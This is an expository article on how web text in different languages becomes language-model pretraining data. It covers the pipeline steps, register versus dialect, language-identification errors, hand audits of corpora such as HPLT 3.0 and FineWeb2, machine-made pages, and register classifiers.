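# Uneven web text across languages and its effect on the register of language models

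## What web text, register and training corpora are

Language models are first trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and most of its text comes from the web. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open English-language model, web pages make up 76% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix. The kinds of text on the web differ by language. News reports are the most common kind in many of the almost 200 languages in the *HPLT 3.0* corpus (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025). In *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), Bible pages and Wikipedia often make up most of the text in the smallest languages. Everyday conversation is scarce in nearly every language. A model trained on such text might write a fluent news item but handle a message between friends badly. Testing this requires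 knowing how web pages become training text and what linguists mean by a kind of text.

### From web page to training text

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Most corpus builders start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web snapshots, rather than run their own crawler. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes the archive as the usual basis for such work. Oepen's team added older crawls from the Internet Archive and refined 7.2 petabytes of raw pages to 30 trillion tokens.

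A raw web page contains code, menus and advertising along with its text, and extraction software tries to keep only the main body. When fluent speakers read samples of HPLT 3.0, they found stray menu items, cut-off sentences and similar extraction errors in an estimated 29 to 43% of the English documents and at most 3% of the German ones, though some of that gap may come from differences in how strict the readers were.

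The next step is language identification, in which a classifier guesses the language of each page and gives the guess a confidence score. Builders discard pages that score too low. Penedo and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each language, at one standard deviation below the median score, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9. A language with a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 would get a cut-off of 0.85. If the classifier has no label for a language, pages in that language are either discarded or labelled as another language.

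Deduplication removes repeated text from a corpus. Exact copies are easy to find because identical texts produce identical hashes (short digital fingerprints). To find near-copies, most builders use MinHash, which compares pages by the short word sequences they share, and then keep one page from each cluster of similar pages. If forty newspapers print the same agency story under their own headers, one copy should remain.

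A quality filter is a rule or classifier that keeps some documents and discards the rest. One common rule drops pages that contain very few of the language's most frequent words; Penedo and colleagues require at least two of them.

Builders do not all take these steps in the same order, or take all of them. Penedo and colleagues deduplicate before they filter, and the Olmo 3 team did the reverse. *CORTEX* (2026), which sets four well-known English pipelines side by side, lists deduplication in all four and extraction of the main body in only three. The Olmo 3 team published its document count after each step:

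| Step | Documents left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| Rule-based filters, English only | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Selection for the training mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

About one document in eighty reached the model. Part of the loss in the second row is text in other languages, but the team still had enough text to be selective. Teams working on a small language do not. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) pooled three existing Somali collections, which together held 1,372,052 documents, or about 588 million tokens. Removing exact copies alone reduced that to 1,182,360 documents.

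The result is a web corpus. Pretraining on it, usually with some books, papers or code mixed in, produces a base model, which can only continue a text. Further training to follow requests turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in a chatbot.

### Register, subject area, dialect and formality

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as a news report, a recipe, a sermon or a chat between friends. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad describe a register by its situation, its common words and structures, and the functions those words and structures serve in that situation. Friends talking face to face discuss their own lives and answer one another, so they often ask questions and say *I*, *we* and *you*. A reporter addresses nobody in particular and leaves personal feelings out, so these features are rare in news.

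Suppose a storm takes the roof off a school sports hall. Here are three invented accounts of it:

| Register | Text | *I*, *we*, *you* and their forms | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | High winds tore the roof off the sports hall of Millbrook Primary School late on Tuesday, the district council said. The school will remain closed until Monday. | 0 in 27 words | 0 |
| Forum post | The roof came off the school sports hall last night. Does anyone know if they will refund bookings? We had Saturday, and I can't get through on the phone. | 2 in 29 words | 1 |
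| Phone message | omg did you see the school?? roof's gone lol. no pe for us till monday i think, you still coming tmrw? | 4 in 21 words | 2 |

Three snippets are too few to support a claim about English. Both news reports and conversations contain nouns and pronouns. Biber and Conrad stress that registers differ in how often such features occur, which only a sample of many texts can show.

All three accounts have the same subject area, which is what a text is about. A phone message about an election and one about a football match differ in subject area but share a register. Papers on training data tend to use the word "domain" for either, and sometimes for a web address. *Organize the Web* (2025) distinguishes topic domains from format domains, and its labelling tool sorts web pages once by each. The Olmo 3 team adopted the 24 topic labels but not the format labels. This let them decide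 how much political text to train the model on, without deciding how much of it came from newspapers and how much from forum arguments.

Dialect depends on the speaker, while register depends on the situation. Teenagers in Lisbon and São Paulo who text their friends use the same register but different dialects. *Fine PT-PT Web* collects European Portuguese separately because multilingual corpora tend to blur regional variants. However, a corpus in the right dialect could still be almost entirely news and so cover few registers.

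Register may well be the larger source of variation of the two. Li, Dunn and Nini (2022), in *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages*, cite authorship research suggesting that two people writing in the same situation usually write more alike than one person does in two different situations. They compared the frequencies of short sequences of words or characters in tweets and Wikipedia articles, and found a stable difference across all 60 languages. Tweets and Wikipedia articles can both be about almost anything, so subject area alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

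Formality is narrower than register. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, treats it as part of style, the way a particular writer words a particular text. An obituary can be ponderous or funny and still be an obituary. By the same reasoning, a chatty newspaper column is not a conversation, and putting the news report above into looser words would not turn it into the phone message. Lee also separates register from genre, using "genre" for recognised categories of text and "register" for the language patterns that go with a situation. The difference hardly matters for sorting web pages, and Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, use the two words interchangeably.

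The register most at issue for language models is the everyday one, used in ordinary conversation and informal messages. In some communities it differs so much from the written language that linguists speak of diglossia, where people write one variety of their language and speak a clearly different one. In Welsh, for example, "I do not know" is *ni wn* in the literary variety and *dw i ddim yn gwybod* in the colloquial one. The literary form marks the person on the verb and puts the negative in front of it, while the colloquial form has an auxiliary verb, then a pronoun, then the negative. Even native speakers may need lessons in literary Welsh. Welsh is a fairly mild case today, milder than Arabic, because people keep the literary variety for the most formal, artistic and religious occasions, and much modern writing falls somewhere in between.

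In a diglossic language, where formal writing and everyday speech use distinct varieties, a corpus of formal text can lack some everyday forms entirely. A corpus of purely literary Welsh, for example, could lack the ordinary way of saying "I don't know". English news has too few instances of *I*, *you* and questions, but it does contain them.

### Three points of comparison

A corpus is skewed only relative to the population it is meant to represent. Douglas Biber argued in 1993, in a paper excerpted in *Corpus representativeness and balance*, that nobody can judge whether a sample is representative until the population has been defined. The Brown and LOB corpora, two early collections of English, had well-defined populations, namely texts printed in 1961 in the United States and the United Kingdom respectively. They are respectable samples of printed English but would be useless as samples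 of conversation, which their compilers did not set out to collect. Linguists still do not agree on what "representative" means, and in *Approaches to Representativeness in Previous Corpus Linguistic Research*, Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) describe ten meanings that are in use.

One point of comparison for a language model is spoken language, which for most people is mostly conversation. No catalogue of conversations exists to sample from, so any figure for the make-up of speech is an estimate.

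Another is the language as written, where it matters greatly whether one counts what people write or what they read. In a 1992 paper also excerpted in *Corpus representativeness and balance*, Atkins, Clear and Ostler observe that a handful of writers produce the tabloids that a huge public reads, while most people seldom write anything long. A corpus could closely match what a country reads and have little in common with what its inhabitants write, which is largely letters and messages.

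The remaining comparison is with the language that users want from a model. In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) call the variety that a model ought to represent its target variety, and they trace many of language models' problems to a mismatch between that target and the training corpus. The target is hard to define because someone may ask a question in the everyday register and want the answer in plain expository prose, so the model has to understand one register and write another. Counting existing texts can't determine how much of each register the model needs.

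Whether a corpus seems to have too much or too little of a register depends on what it is compared with. For the English part of HPLT 2.0, an earlier release of the same corpus, Myntti and colleagues report the number of tokens in each of nine main registers, about 2,850 billion in total. News, which their scheme places inside a broader narrative register, accounts for 404 billion, or roughly 14%. The share is approximate because a page can carry several labels or none. ICE-GB is a corpus of British English that linguists designed by hand, with 500 texts of 2,000 words each. In Lee's breakdown, press news reports make up 20 of its 150 printed texts, or 13%. The web corpus therefore has about the right amount of news when judged against the ICE-GB designers' view of printed English.

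Of the 500 texts in ICE-GB, 300 are speech, and 100 of those are private conversations, face to face or by telephone. In the web corpus, the spoken register, which includes interviews and speeches, comes to 32 billion tokens, or about 1%. Discussion forums add another 11%, though people type those posts for strangers. The web corpus is therefore badly skewed as a sample of spoken English. Whether it suits what users want depends on the product. Recipes and other instructions come to 100 billion tokens, under 4%, which may be ample for a model that drafts press releases but too little for one that answers household questions. ICE-GB's designers chose its proportions, which do not measure what the British say and write, so these figures illustrate the method better than they measure the skew of English.

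### From a suspicion to a remedy

To test whether a language's web text has given a model the wrong habits, researchers first have to measure the text. A register classifier, trained on hand-labelled pages, assigns a register to each document, and the news share is the percentage of the corpus that it labels as news. A reported share needs to specify whether it counts documents or words, because the two can differ widely. If a corpus has 40 news pages of 300 words each and 60 other pages of 900 words each, news makes up 40% of the documents but about 18% of the words. The report also needs to name the label scheme, because schemes define news differently.

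The next step is to find out why the corpus has its particular mix of registers. If people rarely write in other registers on the open web, a builder has to look for text elsewhere, but if a quality filter removed the forum posts, changing the filter may be enough. The model is then tested, with the base and instruction-tuned versions tested separately where possible. One measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

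A language model can do poorly on phone messages for reasons other than its web corpus. A model that is too small, a tokenizer that splits the language into awkward pieces, or later training in following requests could each produce a similar result, so finding the cause is a separate task. After that, it makes sense to change the training mix by adding, dropping or repeating text, and to run the same tests again.

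## Counting the usable text a language has online

Published corpus sizes are a poor guide to how much usable text a language has online, because they also count machine-generated pages and pages in the wrong language. Such pages usually make up a modest share of a large language's corpus, but they can make up nearly all of a small language's.

### Published sizes

English makes up 55% of the 30 trillion tokens in HPLT 3.0, and the other languages make up about 13 trillion. Oepen and colleagues counted the tokens for nine of these languages in their own corpus and in FineWeb2 with the same tokenizer, so the two counts are comparable. The speaker numbers are common estimates, heavily rounded, and cover mostly first-language speakers.

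| Language | HPLT 3.0, billion tokens | FineWeb2, billion tokens | Speakers, millions | HPLT 3.0 tokens per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16,000 | 17,000 (FineWeb) | 400 | 40,000 |
| Spanish | 658 | 329 | 500 | 1,300 |
| French | 584 | 292 | 80 | 7,300 |
| Czech | 126 | 67 | 10 | 12,600 |
| Ukrainian | 81 | 49 | 35 | 2,300 |
| Finnish | 73 | 48 | 5 | 14,600 |
| Norwegian | 52 | 53 | 5 | 10,400 |
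| Basque | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 4,000 |
| Galician | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1,300 |

Speaker numbers are a poor predictor of these sizes. Finnish has about eleven times as many tokens per speaker as Spanish, and Basque has slightly more text than Galician but only a third as many speakers. Tokens per speaker also depend heavily on who is counted as a speaker. The French figure would fall below 2,000 if it included all second-language speakers.

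The sizes also depend on how each corpus is built. HPLT's English part grew from 3.9 trillion tokens in version 2.0 to 16 trillion in version 3.0 because Oepen's team put in almost five times as much raw Common Crawl data, not because the English web had quadrupled. To save computing time, the team removed near-copies only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, but across all crawls for most other languages. A page that turned up in five crawls could therefore be counted five times if it was in English but only once if it was in Finnish. The 55% figure probably overstates English's lead in distinct text.

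Tokens are an awkward unit for comparing languages because tokenizers tend to split the words of less common languages into more pieces, so two corpora with the same number of words can have quite different numbers of tokens. Word counts are a safer measure within a single language.

Some corpora have two published sizes. A catalogue entry for the Faroese part of *HPLT* lists 166 million words after deduplication and 93 million after cleaning. The cleaning removed 69% of the documents but only 44% of the words, because the discarded documents were short, averaging 136 words. The cleaned text amounts to about 1,300 words for each of the roughly 70,000 Faroese speakers. HPLT offered the same two variants for all 193 languages when it announced version 2.0, 21 terabytes deduplicated and 15 terabytes cleaned, and recommended the cleaned one. A size reported without naming the variant could be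 far off for a small language.

### Text in the wrong language

Errors in language identification affect small languages most, because even a low error rate across the rest of a crawl can produce more mislabelled pages than the language has real ones. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, 10,000 of them in a small language. An identifier recognises 90% of those 10,000 but also gives the small language's label to one in 10,000 of all other pages. The resulting corpus has 9,000 correct pages and about 100,000 wrong ones, so only about 8% of it is in the right language.

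These numbers are invented, but the error rate is realistic. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measured an average false positive rate of 0.006% across 1,351 languages for GlotLID, the identifier behind FineWeb2. At that rate, the invented corpus would still be only 13% correct. A confidence cut-off removes some of the wrong pages, but not those mislabelled with high confidence.

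Oepen's team also ran language identification on segments, the short stretches of text that make up a document. On average, 71.5% of a corpus's segments received the label of the corpus's own language. The range is enormous:

| Corpus in HPLT 3.0 | Segments labelled as its own language | Most common other label |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 95% | |
| Russian | 94% | |
| German | 86% | |
| Latgalian | 36% | Latvian, 41% |
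| Venetian | 17% | Italian, 58% |
| Bosnian | 16% | Serbian, 58% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 5% | Arabic, 88% |
| Lombard | 4% | Italian, 30% |
| Sicilian | 2% | Italian, 76% |
| Yue (Cantonese) | 2% | Chinese, 76% |

The second column does not measure the share of real text. In the German corpus, 14% of segments lack the German label, yet fluent readers judged at most 1% of whole documents to be in another language. Names, menu items and scraps of English may account for most of the difference. In the Sicilian corpus, the document labels and the segment labels probably both contain errors. A single line gives a classifier little evidence, and some lines of Sicilian could pass for Italian.

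The evidence is better for Bosnian, where readers judged 66 to 75% of the documents to be in another language, mostly Serbian. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin script, and HPLT's identifier had no label for Serbian in Latin script, so it labelled most of those pages Bosnian and some Croatian. Web addresses also suggest this, since 34% of the "Bosnian" documents come from Serbian addresses and only 15% from Bosnian ones.

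Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, noticed that both HPLT 3.0 and FineWeb2 have much more Bosnian than Serbian, although Serbian has more speakers. Speaker numbers are of little use for predicting a corpus's size, but they can expose an error this large. The researchers' own corpora, CLASSLA-web 2.0, have 1.01 billion words of Bosnian and 3.71 billion of Serbian. They assigned every page with a national web address to that country's language and used a specialised classifier only for addresses such as .com. This method avoids overcounting Bosnian, but it assumes that a site with a Croatian address is written in Croatian.

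It is less clear that every line of Egyptian Arabic has one correct label. For CommonLID, more than eighty volunteers labelled lines of web text in 109 languages. They disagreed on 3.2% of the lines that several people had labelled, and in most of those cases they had chosen two different kinds of Arabic. Many written lines are acceptable as both Egyptian and standard Arabic, so the 5% in the table may well undercount Egyptian text. Czech and Slovak overlap in the same way. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) reports that 55% of the Czech and Slovak material in CHALIS, a benchmark of deliberately hard cases, is valid in both languages. Three common identifiers were right on 22%, 67% and 69% of the 36 sentences that could only be Slovak.

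Ordinary web text is easier than that, but identifiers still do much worse on it than on clean text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested eight identifiers and scored each by F1, which combines precision (the share of texts given a label that are in that language) with recall (the share of a language's texts that receive its label). A perfect score is 100. GlotLID scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the volunteers' web lines. OpenLID-v2, which the HPLT team used, fell from 90.4 to 68.0.

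Part of the drop may come from the choice of languages, since GlotLID's first score averages 204 languages and its second only 96. But the web scores may overstate the identifiers' accuracy. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers to find text for the volunteers, so pages that none of those identifiers recognised had little chance of entering the test.

General-purpose language models are an alternative in principle. In the same tests, GPT-5 came close to GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5) but fell far behind on African ones (66.6 against 90.6). Newer models may have narrowed that gap. Cost is the other obstacle. Šuppa and colleagues estimated that one pass over the Slovak part of FineWeb2 with Claude Sonnet 5 would cost about $90,000, or $12,000 at bare token prices, even with only the first 400 characters of each document.

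### Reading samples by hand

The most direct way to learn what a corpus contains is to read some of it. In the best-known early audit of this kind, *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Julia Kreutzer and colleagues checked 205 corpora from five public collections. They sorted 100 random examples from each, using a scheme simple enough for people who did not speak the language. The corpora of small languages were often mislabelled or contained hardly any usable text. In one set of paired English and Lombard sentences, 12% of the pairs were usable.

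Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied the same scheme to the Lombard corpora available today. About 3.5 million people speak Lombard, in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker read 100 random examples from each corpus and marked them as correct, as boilerplate (repetitive filler), as another language or as no language at all. For the three corpora of plain Lombard text, the last column multiplies the size by the usable share:

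| Corpus | Examples | Usable | Boilerplate | Wrong language or no language | Usable examples implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | 1% | 87% | 193,000 |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 23% | 32% | 154,000 |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 93% | 0% | 340 |

HPLT 3.0 is almost five times the size of Glot500, but it may not contain more usable Lombard. Based on a reading of only 100 examples, the 95% intervals are about 113,000 to 319,000 usable examples for HPLT 3.0 and 122,000 to 187,000 for Glot500. Examples in the two corpora may also differ in length, and a second reader might have judged usability differently.

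The wrong-language text in the HPLT 3.0 sample included Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese, three neighbours of Lombard, but HPLT's own segment labels mainly indicated Italian. The reader's identification is more reliable here, because an automatic identifier has to label a language it doesn't know as one it does. The web addresses also fit the reader's identification, since 65% of the documents come from Swiss sites and Romansh is a Swiss language, although some Lombard speakers live in Switzerland too. The CulturaX sample was all in Lombard, but nearly all of it was bot-generated Wikipedia stubs about towns and stations.

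Audits have become more common since 2022, and the larger corpora look better in them. Native or fluent speakers read an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages of HPLT 3.0. In 19 of them, at most 6% of documents were in the wrong language, even at the upper end of the estimate. The exceptions are Bosnian, Asturian (19 to 31%, much of it Spanish), Croatian (6 to 12%) and Yoruba (4 to 11%). The average share of unique segments also rose, from 52% in HPLT 2.0 to 73% in 3.0, probably because the team now removes near-copies across crawls.

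However, most of the 23 languages are large or European, and no similar progress is evident for languages the size of Lombard. The usable share was 12% in both Lombard audits, but one covered sentence pairs and the other plain text, so they don't show a trend.

### Machine-made pages

A page can be in the right language even though no person wrote it. Websites have published machine-translated and template-generated pages for years, and chatbots have made such pages much cheaper to produce.

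After crawling the South Slavic web in 2024, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues inspected the 250 sites that supplied the most text and removed any that consisted mainly of machine translation, generated text or badly garbled characters. In the western languages of the group, which include Slovenian, Croatian and Serbian, the removed sites had supplied 15% of all texts, compared with 1% in the crawls of 2021 and 2022.

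The two figures are not perfectly comparable, since the earlier inspection covered only Slovenian and Croatian. Garbled characters have nothing to do with text generators, and nobody checked the thousands of smaller sites. Still, a fifteenfold rise is hard to explain without text generators, which Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues also name as the likely cause. Any audit will also date quickly because the web changes so fast. On average, 82% of the texts in their 2024 corpora were absent from the earlier ones.

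Judging page by page is harder than judging whole sites. The readers of HPLT 3.0 also marked documents as "unnatural", a category that covers obvious machine translation, keyword lists and heavy boilerplate. They estimated that 24 to 30% of Czech documents were unnatural, but one Czech reader marked 34% and another 1%.

The audit of Slovak by Šuppa and colleagues gives the most detailed picture for a mid-sized language. Slovak has about five million speakers, and its part of FineWeb2 has 26,470,482 documents, which average 438 words and date from 2013 to 2024. The team gave Claude Sonnet 5 read-only search tools and asked it to find systematic faults, without telling it which ones to look for. In each of three runs, the model could read up to 300 documents and had to express every fault as a rule that selects the affected documents. A native speaker then judged a sample of the documents each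 rule selected, mixed with random documents, without knowing which were which.

| What the rules select | Share of all documents | Documents judged bad |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm on a free hosting service | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam (three rules) | 0.20 to 0.39% per rule | 83 to 100% |
| Czech or mixed Czech and Slovak (two rules) | 0.12 and 0.17% | 53 and 81% |
| Suspected machine-translation farm | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
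| Random documents, for comparison | | 2 of 25 |

The content farm's pages are long, about 1,011 words on average, so 5.32% of the documents supply 12.3% of the words. FineWeb2's filters did not catch them because the language identifier classified them as Slovak with high confidence and no page had enough near-copies to look suspicious. Even much stricter settings would let 87% of the farm through. The farm barely existed before 2022, reached 38.7% of one crawl in early 2023 and had shrunk to 0.39% of the last crawl in the corpus. Two Slovak corpora from different years could therefore differ greatly in quality even if their builders used identical software.

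The model classified pages from the suspected machine-translation farm as machine translations, but the native speaker judged nearly all of them to be usable Slovak. Either the model was wrong, or the translations were good enough to pass. If they were good enough, audits that rely on native readers will undercount machine-translated text.

An auditor with a small budget can manage without search tools. When the team simply showed the same model the 300 documents with the lowest language confidence, the model produced four rules that held up, compared with two or three in each full run, at less than half the cost. Only the full runs gave an exact count of the affected documents. Neither method measures how much bad text the rules miss.

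### From headline size to usable tokens

The Slovak figures are complete enough for a worked example. It is an illustration, since three of the inputs are assumptions.

| Step | Basis | Words left |
|---|---|---|
| Published corpus: 26.47 million documents of 438 words | measured | 11.59 billion |
| Remove everything the six confirmed rules select, 13.1% of words | derived from measurements | 10.08 billion |
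| Remove other bad documents, 4% of the rest | assumed | 9.67 billion |
| Remove stray menus and fragments inside good pages, 2% | assumed | 9.48 billion |

The 13.1% is the audit's total for all seven rules, 16.31% of the words, minus the 3.22% selected by the rule that the native speaker did not support. This assumes that the rule does not overlap with the others. It is important to subtract words rather than documents, because the other six rules select only about 5.8% of the documents, and using that figure would leave most of the content farm's text in the count.

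The 4% deduction for other bad documents is based on the random sample, in which 2 of 25 documents (8%) were bad. The rules already catch roughly half of that 8%, and deducting all of it would count the content farm twice.

Converting words to tokens also requires assuming that Slovak documents are about as long as Czech ones, which average 1,015 tokens in FineWeb2. At that length, a Slovak word comes to roughly 2.3 tokens, so the headline size is 26.7 billion tokens and the usable part is 21.8 billion, or 82% of the total.

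The random sample is the weakest input because it has only 25 documents. The native speaker found 8% of them bad, but the true share could be as high as 25%, which would leave only about 18 billion usable tokens. If the speaker had read 400 random documents and found the same 8%, the interval would have been about 6 to 11%.

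## Measuring which kinds of text make up a language's web corpus

Two corpora with equal amounts of usable text can consist of quite different registers. Researchers have two main ways to find out which registers a corpus contains. They can run a register classifier on every document or, for languages that no classifier covers, count the documents from sites whose contents they already know.

### How a register classifier works

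*Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier with 25 classes. Oepen and colleagues used an updated version to label HPLT 3.0.

Henriksson's team started with 72,504 web pages in 16 languages, about two thirds of them in English. They took pages from the open web without looking for particular registers. Earlier researchers had often picked clear examples of each category, and their classifiers did badly on ordinary pages, many of which don't clearly fit any category.

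Four crowd workers then labelled each English page, and a label counted if at least two of them chose it. In the other languages, a single trained annotator usually did the labelling. When two annotators labelled the same Finnish, French or Swedish pages, they agreed 78 to 84% of the time.

A page can have more than one label. One Swedish page starts with the writer's breakfast before a berry-picking trip and ends with the recipe for that breakfast, so it is both a narrative blog and a recipe. In the training data, a page's labels are a row of 25 zeros and ones, with one digit for each class. This page has four ones, for narrative blog, recipe, and the broader narrative and how-to classes they belong to.

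The team trained XLM-RoBERTa Large, a language model pretrained on 100 languages, to predict that row from the first 512 tokens of a page. They used only the five languages with the most labelled pages (English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish), in equal amounts so that English would not dominate. The model gives each page a score between 0 and 1 for every class, and the page is assigned the classes whose scores reach a threshold. The team tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the best F1 on pages set aside for choosing it.

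Suppose a page scores 0.81 for narrative, 0.62 for news report and 0.37 for opinion. At 0.4, the threshold used for HPLT, the page counts as narrative and as news. At 0.35 it would also count as opinion, and at 0.65 it would no longer count as news. Raising the threshold likewise lowers the share of a whole corpus that counts as news. Since a page can have several labels or none, the labels' shares don't have to add up to 100%.

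### CORE and X-GENRE

The 25 classes come from the CORE scheme, which has nine main classes and 16 subclasses. News reports belong to the narrative class, along with sports reports and narrative blogs. Editorials belong to a different main class, informational persuasion, which also includes text written to sell something.

X-GENRE is a simpler scheme with nine labels and no narrower classes. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues used it for CLASSLA-web 2.0, their corpora of seven South Slavic languages. They gave each text one label, or "Mix" if no label scored above 0.8.

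| | CORE | X-GENRE |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 9 main, 16 narrower | 9 |
| Labels per document | Several, one or none | One |
| News reports | A narrower class within narrative | A class of their own |
| Online discussion | Interactive discussion | Forum |
| Average F1 | 77 on the five training languages, 66 on eleven others | 85 on a set of European languages |
| Large corpora labelled | HPLT 3.0, 104 languages | CLASSLA-web 2.0, seven languages |

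The F1 scores in the table come from different test pages, so they don't show that X-GENRE is more accurate. Henriksson and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same models on the same pages with each set of labels. X-GENRE and the full 25 CORE classes both averaged 77, and the nine main CORE classes averaged 79. X-GENRE scored much higher in an earlier study, 80 against 66, but that study used a smaller model, split CORE into 47 classes and allowed only one label per text. CORE therefore seems the better choice where it is available, because it gives more detail with almost no loss of accuracy.

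Larger models did not raise the scores, but leaving out the 24% of pages whose labels looked unreliable raised the average to about 90. The average on those pages alone was about 40. One of them urges people to give up meat on Mondays. It is clearly meant to persuade, but it sells nothing and is not an editorial, so it fits none of the narrower classes. Perhaps a quarter of web pages similarly lack a clear register, which a better classifier can't fix.

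The bigger problem for measuring everyday language is that neither scheme has a class for private conversation. The closest either scheme comes to everyday language is public discussion in forums and comments. CORE's spoken class covers interviews and speeches, and in Finnish the words that contributed most to this label include those for "chairman", "honourable" and "in the parliament". The spoken class is also one of the two with the lowest scores, and nearly all its training examples are in English. A classifier can show that news dominates a corpus, but it gives only indirect evidence of how much everyday language the corpus contains.

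### Languages without training pages

HPLT 3.0 has register labels for 104 languages, at least 88 of which are missing from the 16-language collection of hand-labelled pages. The classifier can label these languages because XLM-RoBERTa was pretrained on text in many languages, but its accuracy on them is largely unknown. On the eleven languages with test pages but no training pages, its F1 ranged from 51 for Japanese to 82 for Urdu.

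The scores for Urdu and Hindi (79) offer some reassurance about related languages such as Nepali and Bengali, but each score comes from only 160 pages and mostly reflects the common classes. If every class counts equally, Hindi falls to 70 and Urdu to 62.

The remedy is to label some pages in the language itself. In tests with Finnish, accuracy was high after about 1,000 training pages. In *ParsCORE*, Razzaghi, Henriksson and Laippala (2026) labeled 2,000 Persian documents from HPLT 3.0 and reached an F1 of 76, close to the average for the five training languages. They also rejected 700 documents, mostly headlines, lists, junk or text in another language, as unfit for a register label.

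Their work also suggests that HPLT's threshold leaves some documents in rare registers unlabeled. The random part of the Persian sample contained only 12 spoken documents. To find more, the team looked at documents that HPLT's classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.4 for a rare class, just too low to receive the label, and ended up with 153. Lowering the threshold would recover such documents, but it would also label more documents incorrectly.

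### Counting sites

If a site publishes only one kind of text, its address can stand in for a register label. Penedo and colleagues used this method on the smaller languages in FineWeb2:

1. For each language, they worked out what share of the documents came from each site.
2. They averaged each site's share across languages, which brought out the sites that supply many languages at once.
3. They went through the top sites by hand and marked 39 as Bible-related and four as belonging to Wikipedia or its sister projects.
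4. They added up each language's documents from the marked sites.

The method needs no training data and works in any language, but it can overcount or undercount scripture. The 39 sites include those of the Jehovah's Witnesses and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which publish articles and advice as well as scripture. However, a site that matters in only one language has a low average and is unlikely to make the list. The list also has no sites devoted to the Quran or to Hindu scripture.

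The same approach can estimate a news share if someone who knows the language labels its largest sites. Suppose the 30 largest sites supply 80% of a corpus's words, and the newspapers among them supply 60%. The share from news sites is then between 60% and 80%, because the unlabelled sites, which supply the other 20%, could include no news sites or only news sites. This estimate classifies text by its publisher, and newspaper sites also carry recipes, columns and readers' comments, which a register classifier would try to separate.

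Listing a corpus's most frequent phrases is a useful check on either method, and it can show what much of the text is for without training a classifier. Oepen and colleagues found the word for "Jehovah" 42,000 times in the Ewe part of HPLT 3.0. In the Indonesian part, "slot online" occurs 33 million times, and in the North Azerbaijani part, the name of a betting company occurs 20 million times.

### Published register shares

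In HPLT 3.0, narrative tends to be the most common main class. In the larger European languages, informational persuasion tends to match or overtake it. Oepen and colleagues list these examples:

| Language | Narrative, share of documents | Informational persuasion, share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 84% | |
| Odia | 81% | |
| Malayalam | 79% | |
| Somali | 77% | |
| Bengali | 77% | |
| Kannada | 73% | |
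| Polish | 28% | 36% |
| Czech | 27% | 37% |
| Slovak | 27% | 36% |
| Dutch | 27% | 32% |
| German | 27% | 31% |
| French | 25% | 32% |
| Danish | 24% | 33% |

The researchers chose these languages to illustrate two patterns, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence about languages in between. Selling text is prominent within informational persuasion, but the class also includes editorials and other persuasive pages, so the Czech share of selling text alone must be below 37%.

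The narrative column includes sports reports, blogs and other narratives as well as news reports, so it overstates the share of news. In the finished Persian corpus, about two thirds of the documents whose only label was a kind of narrative were news reports. With the same split, Nepali's 84% would mean roughly 55% news reports. The real figure may well be higher, since news reports are the most prominent kind of narrative across HPLT 3.0. HPLT publishes the scores with the documents, so anyone can count the news reports separately.

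The random part of the Persian sample is valuable because people assigned the labels:

| Main class | Labels in the random sample | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 359 | 30% |
| Informational persuasion | 287 | 24% |
| Informational description | 251 | 21% |
| Opinion | 149 | 13% |
| Interactive discussion | 43 | 4% |
| How-to | 35 | 3% |
| Lyrical | 28 | 2% |
| Machine-translated | 20 | 2% |
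| Spoken | 12 | 1% |

These are shares of labels, so a document with two labels counts twice. The random sample is the right one to use because the team later added documents from rare classes. In the finished corpus, spoken text has 6% of the labels, six times its share in the random sample. Training collections for other languages can mislead in a similar way. Henriksson's English pages, for example, came from Google searches and include far fewer commercial pages and legal notices than the pages from Common Crawl.

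CLASSLA-web 2.0 provides the best comparison between languages, because Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues collected web text in all seven languages in 2024 and labelled it with the same classifier. News is the largest class in every language. It makes up more than 70% of texts in Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin, but 30 to 40% in Croatian and Slovenian. Promotion makes up 12 to 20% in Slovenian, Croatian and Bulgarian, and less in the other four.

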